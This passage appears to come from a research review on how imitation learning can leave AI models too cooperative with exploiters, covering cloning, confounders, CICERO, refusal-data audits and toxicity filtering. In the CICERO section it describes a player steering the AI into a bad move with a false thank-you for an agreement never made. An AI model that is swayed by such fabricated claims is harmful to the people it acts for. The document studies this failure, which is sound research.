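Suppose half of the demonstrators play tit-for-tat, the other half always cooperate, and all of them face a partner who defects in all ten rounds. The tit-for-tat players cooperate once and the others ten times, so the average cooperation rate is 55%. A clone that sees only the partner's last move learns to cooperate half the time after a defection, because half of the demonstrators' responses to defection are cooperative. It cooperates in the first round and in an average of 4.5 of the other nine, so its average cooperation rate is also 55%, even though no demonstrator decided at random whether to retaliate.

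A partner who always defects against a tit-for-tat player earns 14 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. Against the clone, the same partner earns 5 in the first round and an average of 3 in each later round, for a total of 32. Always defecting therefore earns more than cooperating against the clone, even though it earns less against half of the demonstrators.

A clone that sees the whole history can do better. It would still cooperate half the time after the first defection, but it would then stay consistent with that response, playing tit-for-tat if it had retaliated and continuing to cooperate if it had not. This reproduces the mixture of people instead of blending their rules, though a partner could still exploit the clone in half of its games. Language models can in principle imitate people this way, because they predict from the whole conversation so far.

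Cloning pooled data from demonstrators with different aims can produce a strategy that serves every one of those aims worse than another strategy would. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in some tasks even with unlimited data. It gives the example of two expert drivers, one who values speed and one who values safety. A clone of both drives fast in some situations and cautiously in others, which may serve neither aim well. The paper's remedy is to pool the experts' data where they agree and train a separate clone for each expert where they disagree, which requires knowing who produced each piece of data.

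An early attempt to clone human players shows that an average can be misleading. In *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) gathered 168,386 decisions from earlier experiments. They kept the 8,257 sequences with a complete history of the last nine moves, trained their learners on 8,000 of them and tested on the other 257. During training, each learner received feedback on whether its choice matched the person's. Only some of the learners took the history of play into account.

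In Lin and colleagues' study, people's cooperation rate fell from about 70% to about 40% over the course of a game, and learners that ignored the history matched this decline best. The researchers suggested that people may not consider the context when they play, but the laboratory evidence on conditional cooperation makes that unlikely. The test compared cooperation rates over time, and the average can decline smoothly even when each person stops cooperating abruptly after a partner defects, if they stop in different rounds. The researchers also noticed that two learners with low error scores had learned nothing and were choosing at random, so this kind of score cannot distinguish conditional cooperation from random choice.

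Language models showed a similar mismatch in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), by Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues. The researchers reran a large human experiment with nine open-weight models in place of the people. Each player was placed in a network and chose each round whether to cooperate with all its neighbours or defect against all of them. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

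The models differed widely in how much they cooperated. The researchers chose the model whose average cooperation rate was closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, and ran it on two networks. One was a regular lattice, in which players have four neighbours on average, and the other was an uneven network, in which they have between 2 and 16. In half of the conditions, the neighbours changed every round. The table gives the average cooperation rate and its standard deviation across players, which measures how much individuals differed.

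| Network | People: average | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 points | 29.1% | 6.9 points |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 points | 31.4% | 14.8 points |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 points | 23.8% | 4.7 points |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 points | 36.1% | 8.9 points |

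The averages for the simulated players and the people differed by 4 to 9 percentage points, and cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both groups. But in three of the four conditions, the simulated players were much more like one another than the people were.

People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did. The model's response was often steeper, and on the fixed lattice, simulated players that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated. Among players that had just cooperated, the model's chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on the network. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random. This reduced the largest of these errors from 40 points to 26, but the simulated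 players' decision rules still did not match people's.

These models had not been trained on the experiment's data, so their mismatch does not directly test cloning. The researchers suggest that assistant training may have narrowed the range of behaviour. The results come from one experiment and one style of prompt, but they show that similar cooperation rates can occur with quite different responses to defection. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's reciprocity gap to find out whether it cooperates conditionally.

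## Learning by watching: missing information about causes and consequences

A learner can go wrong even when the record contains plenty of refusals, because the record doesn't show what the demonstrators knew when they decided whom to refuse. It also lacks counterfactual experience, which is information about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

### A record that makes refusing look harmful

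Suppose half of all partners are reliable and half are opportunists. Reliable partners cooperate 95% of the time whatever the other side does. Opportunists cooperate 20% of the time if the other side keeps cooperating, and 70% of the time if it refuses. The demonstrators know which partners are opportunists and refuse only them.

| Partner | Cooperates if indulged | Cooperates if refused |
|---|---|---|
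| Reliable | 95% (in the record) | 95% (never observed) |
| Opportunist | 20% (never observed) | 70% (in the record) |

Refusing makes no difference to reliable partners and raises the cooperation of opportunists by 50 points, an average gain of 25 points. In the record, however, partners cooperate 95% of the time when indulged and 70% when refused, so refusing seems to lower cooperation by 25 points. The record is misleading because the demonstrators refused the partners who were less cooperative to begin with. The partner's type is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

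A longer record would not help, because the demonstrators never indulge an opportunist. The data would look the same even if opportunists cooperated 95% of the time when indulged, in which case refusing them would be a mistake.

A clone that can't see its partners' types copies the overall frequency of refusals, so it refuses half of its partners at random. Its partners cooperate 70% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the demonstrators' partners. A learner that picks the action with the better recorded outcome will indulge everyone. It expects partners to cooperate 95% of the time, but they cooperate only 57.5% of the time because the opportunists exploit it. A language model could make either mistake, since text describes both what people did and how it turned out.

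If the record did include each partner's type, a clone could copy the demonstrators perfectly. But the record would still lack the 20% figure, so the clone would have no evidence that refusing opportunists helps and no way to predict what would happen if it stopped refusing them.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example from driving. Drones film cars on a highway, and a learner tries to copy how the drivers accelerate. The drivers respond partly to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drones can't see. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the drivers always choose correctly and score 1. A learner that perfectly reproduces how often drivers accelerate in each situation it can see scores 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

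Zhang and colleagues also proved that cloning matches the demonstrator's performance if the learner has every input the demonstrator used and no other hidden factor affects both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome. The result also holds when some inputs are missing, as long as the remaining inputs account for every link between choice and outcome other than the effect of the choice itself.

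Demonstrators often know more than the learner, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hidden confounders are generally present when they do. A supplier may refuse credit because of something a colleague said about the customer, and a transcript of the refusal would not show that reason. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes such private knowledge from factors that the demonstrator can't observe either. A heatwave might make both sides of a negotiation short-tempered without either noticing why. Refusals and defections would then tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

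### How a false thank-you fooled an imitation policy

CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, shows what can happen when a learner mistakes a consequence for a cause. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes one component of CICERO as an imitation policy, a model trained on human games to predict players' moves from the board and the conversation.

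In one position, the imitation policy was playing England and gave a probability of about 94% to sending an army to Norway, a natural move. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which Russia would much prefer. England had never agreed to this, but the policy now gave Belgium a probability of 85%. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), which announced the system, describes a similar trick. If a player wrote that they were glad the agent had agreed to move its unit out of Paris, the agent might do so even if the move was a clear blunder.

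Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the model got cause and effect wrong. In human games, players tend to send such messages only after a real agreement. The agreement leads to both the message and the move, so the message predicts the move well, but sending it does not create an agreement. Unlike in the partner example, the relevant information was available, because the model received the conversation as input and could in principle have detected that nobody had agreed to anything. Diplomacy players also lie often, so the training data contained plenty of dishonesty, but apparently not this particular lie.

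Simulated games revealed another misleading correlation. One agent played against six copies of another, with 280 games for each pairing. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3%. In the table, the "talkative" versions send about four times as many messages.

| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICERO agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
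| Talkative imitation agent | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Talkative CICERO | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Against imitation agents, an agent's score depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent. Their content hardly mattered, and removing the filters that caught nonsensical messages did not lower the score. In the human data, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents had learned this correlation, so anyone could exploit them by sending them many messages.

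### How planning corrected the mistake

CICERO doesn't simply play the move its imitation policy predicts. It uses a planning algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player wants to score well while staying close to what people usually do. If τ is the imitation policy, each player chooses the policy π that maximises:

expected score of π − λ × (distance of π from τ)

The number λ sets how much weight the imitation policy gets. A separate neural network, the value network, estimates the expected score. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in games where CICERO played against copies of itself while staying close to human play.

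CICERO first predicts what the other players will do. These predictions take into account both the conversation and what would benefit each player, so a promise carries less weight if the player who made it would gain by breaking it. CICERO makes no separate judgement about whether a message is a lie. It then chooses the action a with the highest value of:

expected score of a + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

For example, suppose the imitation policy gives Belgium a probability of 85% and Norway 15%. Belgium then gets a bonus over Norway of 0.003 × ln(85/15), or about 0.005. CICERO will still choose Norway if its expected share of the final score is more than about half a percentage point higher with that move. The conversation can therefore decide between moves of similar value, but it can't make CICERO choose a move that the value network rates as clearly worse.

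The paper gives an example that resembles conditional cooperation. CICERO, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO withdraws its fleet and begins moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies with hostility, CICERO attacks and keeps its armies in place to defend. In a third version, England agrees but asks France to vacate two territories, which would leave France exposed. CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

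In 40 games against people in an online league, CICERO averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. This result reflects the whole system, not just the planning. The value network supplies much of the information that the demonstrations lack, because it estimates outcomes even for moves that nobody made. When CICERO used a value network trained only on human games, its score fell from 32.0% to 25.8% against six imitation agents, and from 14.3% to 8.2% against six standard CICERO agents.

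*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used CICERO's value network to detect deceptive proposals. A classifier received the text of each message and three estimates from the network: how much the recipient would gain if the proposer kept its word, how much the recipient would lose if the proposer broke it, and how much the proposer would gain if the recipient complied. About 95% of the messages the classifier flagged were lies, though this figure does not measure how many lies it missed. A version of Llama 3 that was asked to judge messages directly flagged almost half as deceptive, whereas players in the human games used for the study had marked only about 5% of their messages as lies.

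The board game Diplomacy has fixed rules and a final score, so developers can train a value network by having the system play against itself. Most human negotiations have neither, which makes it much harder to estimate what a refusal would have achieved.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A model can also be misled by its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games correctly learns that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. But when the model itself has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

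The mistake comes from treating the model's own choice as if the expert had made it. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. A model that treats its own action as evidence uses:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The correct calculation leaves out the middle term, because the model chose a without knowing θ:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, meaning an action that the hidden fact did not influence.

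In the partner example, this error can make a clone more trusting each time its partner exploits it. Suppose the demonstrators choose the wrong response to a partner 1% of the time. A clone meets a new partner who is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist. The clone happens to cooperate, and the partner defects. The table shows the probability that the partner is reliable if this keeps happening.

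| Times the clone cooperated and the partner defected | Clone's own moves treated as evidence | Clone's own moves treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 6% |
| 2 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.02% |

The middle column would be correct for someone watching a demonstrator. If a demonstrator who knows the partner keeps cooperating after several defections, the partner is probably reliable and the defections were bad luck. But the clone cooperated without that knowledge, so its own cooperation is not evidence about the partner. A clone that happens to refuse at the start makes the opposite mistake. It will treat its refusal as evidence that the partner is an opportunist, and may go on refusing someone reliable.

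Ortega and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The model had to imitate an expert who usually picked the best machine. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one of three 20-round runs and mostly repeated a wrong choice in the other two. When it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

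Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test for 2,000 rounds in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some settings, the clone picked a machine at random and stayed with it, even when feedback repeatedly showed that the choice was wrong. In others, it eventually matched the expert. A small change in the settings could change which outcome occurred. Clones did better when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's choices were then weaker evidence of which machine was right. The partner example has a similar threshold. If the demonstrators chose wrongly more than about one time in 17, each defection would lower the clone's trust instead of raising it.

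In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with simulated control tasks, cloning performed worse when the learner could see the history. History helps a clone of many people stay consistent, as the previous section explained, but the clone can also misread its own past actions in that history. Learners that practised in the environment used the history to work out what the expert knew.

### When the error arises and how to remove it

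The error arises only if the demonstrators acted on information that the model lacks. If they used only information the model also has, the model learns nothing more from their actions and can safely treat its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the model can largely infer the hidden fact from its other observations. A language model that has read a clear account of a partner's past behaviour is therefore at less risk of this error than one that meets a stranger.

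Language models are vulnerable to this problem because they predict each word partly from their own earlier words. Bakhtin and colleagues observed that a dialogue model imitates the style of its earlier messages, so one short or incoherent message makes more of them likely. Similarly, an assistant that has given in several times might keep giving in because its earlier replies resemble those of someone with good reason to trust the other person. Neither Ortega and colleagues nor Bakhtin and colleagues tested this.

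More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve the problem, even if they include every possible sequence of events. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model takes its own action, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done, and training makes the model more likely to choose the expert's action. The expert must be available during training.

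*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can also improve without an expert, by training on the results of its own actions. The experiment used a padlock with 15 switches, ten of which had the same correct setting in every game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the model learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the other five, even though it was guessing. Further training on its own attempts, including the failures, reduced a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The researchers argue that assistant training may have a similar effect, since it often uses a model's own outputs, but they tested only small models in simple games.

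They also identified a related mistake about consequences. In a card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If people play at random, two thirds of the winners will have started with a heart. A model trained on these games and asked to produce a winning one will therefore usually start with a heart, although it could win every time by picking three diamonds. Refusing to cooperate with an opportunist could look unwise for the same reason. Refusal may pay off only if the person who refuses later accepts amends, and many people in the data may have let the quarrel continue.

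### Learning how to experiment from demonstrations

Passive training could still teach a learner how to find missing causal information. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that demonstrations can teach a strategy of experimenting first and then using the results to reach a goal. The learner doesn't need to know in advance what each action causes, as long as it can experiment once deployed.

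Their first test used five variables, A to E, that influenced one another in ways that changed from game to game. An expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects and then took the action that would best increase a chosen variable. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the expert. In the training games, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test games, the strongest influence on E was D or worked through D. The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

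A second set of tests used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined the reward, and the network had to discover which by altering objects and seeing what happened. It learned to do this, and could also do it with new combinations of features and harder starting arrangements. During training the network also had to predict written explanations of each result, and it learned less readily without them. In a separate test, the rewarded objects in the training data were unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the network could not tell from the data alone which feature mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and explanations about other features had a similar effect.

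The researchers then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. When the third feature was relevant instead, Chinchilla could apply the strategy only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

This is good evidence that a passive learner isn't limited to the causal relationships in its training data. It suggests that demonstrations of cooperation could teach a model to test unfamiliar partners. In the partner example, cooperating once and seeing the partner defect raises the probability that the partner is an opportunist from 50% to 94%, provided that the learner treats its own move as a test. The learner could then refuse to cooperate and see whether the partner's behaviour improves.

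These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues. The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' study started each game without knowing the answer and discovered it through experiments that the learner could also see. The demonstrators in the partner example already know whom to refuse, so their record contains no experiments to copy. Whether passive training helps therefore depends on whether human data include examples of people finding out whom to trust, and preferably explaining how, which purely courteous exchanges would rarely provide.

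Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, whereas two people who respond to each other form a loop. Their networks had a practically unlimited supply of demonstrations, and the Chinchilla prompts used examples chosen because they worked well. The researchers do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some active training to learn more reliable strategies. They also cite earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues in which cloned agents performed poorly on a related task.

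*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with both people and language models. Participants had to work out which of four objects switched on a machine, and whether any one of those objects was enough or all of them were needed together. Some people chose their own tests, while others watched a matched participant's tests and saw the same results. When the machine needed all the right objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and 12% succeeded.

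Six language models also chose their own tests. On the harder rule, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials (92%), while 34 of 51 people (67%) did so. The other five models each succeeded in 1 to 15 of their 24 trials. GPT-5's result shows that a language model can experiment well, but not that GPT-5 learned to do so passively, since its developers used reinforcement learning as well as text prediction.

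The machine in this experiment also followed a fixed rule, regardless of what the participants did. An opportunist who suspects a test can cooperate until it ends, and a reliable partner may resent being refused for no apparent reason.

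## How much exploitation and refusal human data contain

The argument that imitation fails to teach when to withhold cooperation assumes that the data contain few situations in which someone has just defected. The general text that base models learn from contains many, including fraud, betrayal and revenge. Most assistant demonstrations probably contain few, but there seems to be no published count for either kind of data. Such a count would have to identify exploitation episodes, in which one side takes advantage of the other's cooperation and the other side responds.

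### Conflict in general text

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted about 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and format. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. By topic, crime and law made up 3.1% of the text, social life (family, friends and relationships) 4.8%, and politics 7.9%. By format, personal blogs made up 22.9%, news articles 9.0%, comment sections and forums 8.3%, and creative writing 1.9%.

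Even 3.1% of this corpus is 6.2 billion tokens, the equivalent of more than 40,000 novels, and developers now train on trillions of tokens. But each page is labeled with only one topic, which doesn't show what events the page describes. A page about crime may be a list of statutes, while a page about football may describe a bitter contract dispute. Financial crime is also counted under finance and business. The number of exploitation episodes therefore can't be calculated from these shares, although billions of tokens about crime, politics and relationships probably contain many.

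Some older collections include sources with even more conflict. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection, includes court filings and judicial opinions, film subtitles, 118 gigabytes of books, and emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). Ordinary web crawls contain relatively little legal text, so *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) recommends adding court records and similar sources.

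The amount of conflict in training data also depends on how developers filter the text. Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used quality filters. The first, which keeps pages with high educational value, cut comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4% of the text, social life from 4.8% to 1.3%, and user reviews, where customers warn others about bad sellers, from 1.9% to 0.2%. The second, which keeps pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations, raised comment sections to 12.4% and creative writing to 5.4%. Developers can therefore change how much conflict the training data contain without intending to.

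### Describing exploitation and responding to it

Much of this text describes exploitation in the third person, often after the facts are settled. For example, a newspaper report on a fraud names the swindler in the first paragraph, but the victim had to decide whether to keep paying while the swindler still seemed friendly. A model can learn from the report how frauds usually unfold, but the report may contain no example of the decision as the victim faced it.

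Third-person accounts can include what people knew when they refused someone, which a bare record of their actions often leaves out. A novel, a court judgment or an advice column may describe why one person stopped trusting another and whether a later apology was enough. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations helped passive learners generalise, so these accounts could teach a model a lot about when refusal makes sense.

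Email archives and forum arguments come closer to demonstrations, because each message is someone's actual response to the previous one. A base model learns to predict both the victim's messages and the cheat's, but assistant training largely determines how the model behaves in its own role. So a model might write a convincing letter from a cheated landlord and still accept one excuse after another when it collects rent as someone's assistant.

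### What assistant demonstrations contain

Developers rarely publish the data they use for assistant training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared the official assistant versions of several open models and found large differences in their refusal behaviour, but could not trace the causes because the datasets were secret. One version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of the harmful requests it was tested on. Audits have to rely on public datasets, which may not resemble the private ones.

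In the most relevant audit, *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public instruction and chat datasets and sorted them into 16 categories. Some categories cover things an assistant should not do, such as helping with a crime, revealing private information or disobeying the developer's instructions. Others cover things it cannot do because it lacks a skill or information, or because the request makes no sense. No category covers refusing someone because they misused earlier help or broke an agreement.

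The refusals in these categories usually depend on what the person asks for rather than how the person has behaved. An assistant could learn all of them perfectly and still have a reciprocity gap of zero. It would refuse to help anyone forge an invoice but keep granting refunds to a customer who had already lied to get three.

The datasets may contain refusals aimed at exploiters even though there is no category for them. The researchers based their categories partly on earlier lists of harmful requests, so an annotator who found such a refusal would have had to file it under something else. The total of 8,650 refusals can't show how common refusals are either, because the researchers searched for replies similar to refusals they had already found. They also report that some public datasets deliberately filter refusals out, and that many of the refusals they found were a single short sentence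 without a reason. A learner would struggle to work out from those when refusing is right.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which human values appear in data used to train AI assistants. They labelled 6,501 examples from an Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen between pairs of replies. About 37% concerned finding information for immediate use, and 31% concerned learning for its own sake. The least common category, at 3.1%, was justice and rights, which includes making up for past wrongs. A classifier trained on these labels assigned that category to 1.76% of the preferred replies in the full Anthropic dataset, 0.17% of a set of instructions answered by GPT-4, and 0.04% of a set of questions and answers from OpenAI.

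Even when wrongdoing comes up, it is often directed at someone other than the assistant. In one of Obi and colleagues' examples, a user wants to rob a dentist and the assistant replies that this is a bad idea. The assistant is protecting the dentist, and the user has not taken advantage of the assistant's help.

None of these audits measures exploitation episodes. Obi and colleagues' classifier processed at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each example, while an exploitation episode usually takes several turns. The format of the data is better evidence for the premise than the percentages. Two of the three datasets they examined pair a single request with a single reply, so they contain no earlier exchange in which anyone could have defected. A proper audit would search longer conversations for cases where one side helps and the other takes advantage, and record what the helper does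 next. It would also need to count separately the cases where the other side makes amends, since those are the ones that teach forgiveness.

### Base models and assistants as predictors of people

If general text conveys how people respond to exploitation, base models should be good at predicting what people do in repeated games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this with 120 pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a base model and an assistant-trained version from the same developer.

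The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller recommends products over 20 rounds and a buyer decides whether to trust the recommendations.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to deal with someone else.
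- In the repeated matrix games, 195 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, a model received the rules, the person's role and the history so far. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated how strongly these predictions correlated with what people did. In each pair of models, the one with the higher correlation won the comparison.

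The table lists wins for base models first, then wins for assistant-trained models. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model put too little probability on the permitted answers or in which both models predicted people poorly.

| Game | Human decisions | All rounds | Round one | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
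| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81–13 | not analysed | not analysed |
| Total | 10,050 | 213–22 | | |

Base models won 213 comparisons to 22, but assistant-trained models led in the first round, before the players had any history. Their first-round leads in persuasion and negotiation are small enough to be due to chance, but their lead in bargaining probably isn't. Shapira and colleagues did not analyse the matrix games by round, because every player faces one of only two situations in the first round.

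The results also reversed in games that people played only once. Across 2,416 such games, covering about 93,000 human decisions, assistant-trained models predicted people's choices better in 57 comparisons and worse in 14. They were ahead in all 12 types of game, including one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They were also better at predicting choices between lotteries, which involve no other player, in 62 comparisons and worse in 28.

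In the one-shot games, the assistant-trained models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices were also fairly close to it, with a correlation of 0.62. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training shifts a model's predictions towards how people are supposed to behave. This makes the predictions more accurate when people behave roughly as theory recommends, but less accurate once they retaliate, bluff or build a reputation.

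### Why later training could weaken reciprocity

The base models learned what they knew about how people respond to one another from text, and the assistant-trained versions learned from the same text. The assistant-trained versions made weaker predictions in later rounds, which suggests that text does convey reciprocity and that assistant training makes a model less likely to express it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suspected something similar when their simulated players were too alike.

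Several checks support this reading. Base models still won about five comparisons for each one they lost when both models received the same prompt format, whether plain text or the assistant's chat format. General damage from the extra training is unlikely to explain the result, because the assistant-trained models were better at predicting one-shot games and lotteries. In the persuasion game, the base models' advantage was 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the product's quality, and so could lie about it, and 2.3 to 1 when the seller did not.

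Shapira and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on the training objective from the first section, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from the earlier model. With the usual measure of distance, the best solution is:

new probability ∝ earlier probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the earlier model cooperates 90% of the time after a partner cooperates and 40% of the time after a partner defects, a reciprocity gap of 50 points. If raters always score cooperation 2β higher than defection, training multiplies the odds of cooperating by e², or about 7.4, in both situations. Cooperation rises to 98.5% after a partner cooperates and 83% after a partner defects, so the gap shrinks to about 15 points. The model now retaliates against only 17% of defections, down from 60%.

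The same mechanism can strengthen reciprocity. If raters preferred refusal after a defection by the same margin, cooperation in those cases would fall to 8% and the gap would widen to 90 points. Shapira and colleagues did not examine the rating data, so their results are consistent with this mechanism but do not establish it.

The evidence is weakest in the repeated matrix games, which are closest to this problem. The base models' typical lead in correlation there was 0.04 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.11 for those with at least 14 billion, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 in bargaining. The matrix-game results also combine the prisoner's dilemma with the Battle of the Sexes, so they do not isolate responses to defection. From the second round on, the models could see a person's earlier choices, so base models may lead partly because they are better at continuing an individual's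 pattern. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

### Predicting people is different from playing

A model that predicts people well does not necessarily behave as they do. It could correctly predict that a cheated customer will stop paying, but keep paying when it acts for a cheated customer. Conversely, a program that always plays tit-for-tat would resist exploitation but predict people badly, because people forgive, make mistakes and differ from one another.

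Correlation also misses errors that can affect how a model plays. A model that overestimated cooperation by 20 percentage points in every situation would have the same correlation as one that got the level right. A low correlation doesn't show whether a model expects too much forgiveness or too much retaliation. The study therefore can't establish that assistant training makes models too forgiving. Testing that requires looking at the moves models themselves make in repeated games and bargaining.

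The difference remained when the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, with base models winning 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. When they told the models to act selfishly, base models won 100 to 6. However, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and an assistant that could think first might do better.

The human data are also limited because people in all four kinds of game played against language models or moves that GPT-4 had produced in advance. Players in the matrix games knew that their opponent might be artificial, but nobody told the players in the other games. All the models were open-weight, because developers of closed models rarely release the base versions.

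### What happens when developers remove bad text

If developers removed exploitation episodes from the training data, the model might stop exploiting others but also become worse at recognising exploitation. Research on toxic language offers an analogy.

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. To filter out toxic text, they used a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and similar content. The strictest filter removed all text scoring above 0.3 from a large web corpus, leaving about 61% of it. The resulting model's tendency to produce toxic text was 52% lower than that of a model trained on the full corpus.

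Its ability to recognise toxic text also fell, by an average of 5.2% across four tests. The largest drop was from 84.2 to 75.6, where guessing would score 50. When the researchers instead removed the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores, recognition improved by 1.4% while toxic output rose by 15.6%. Having less training data doesn't explain the loss, since a quality filter that removed more than half of the corpus improved recognition by 1.8%.

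The researchers trained every model on labelled examples of toxic text before testing recognition, but this training did not fully make up for what the filter had removed. If the same is true of exploitation, adding a few examples during assistant training might not fully replace what a model would have learned from general text. Still, the loss was modest, and a milder filter that kept 86% of the corpus lowered recognition by only 1.6%.

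*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model trained on toxic text is easier to correct later. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

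| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Weak steering on the 4chan model worked better than strong steering on the clean one and did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. With steering, toxicity was lowest when around 10% of the training text was toxic, and it rose again beyond that.

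Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so some concepts overlap. In a small artificial example, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. A concept with less overlap is easier to adjust without disturbing the rest. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of the clean model.

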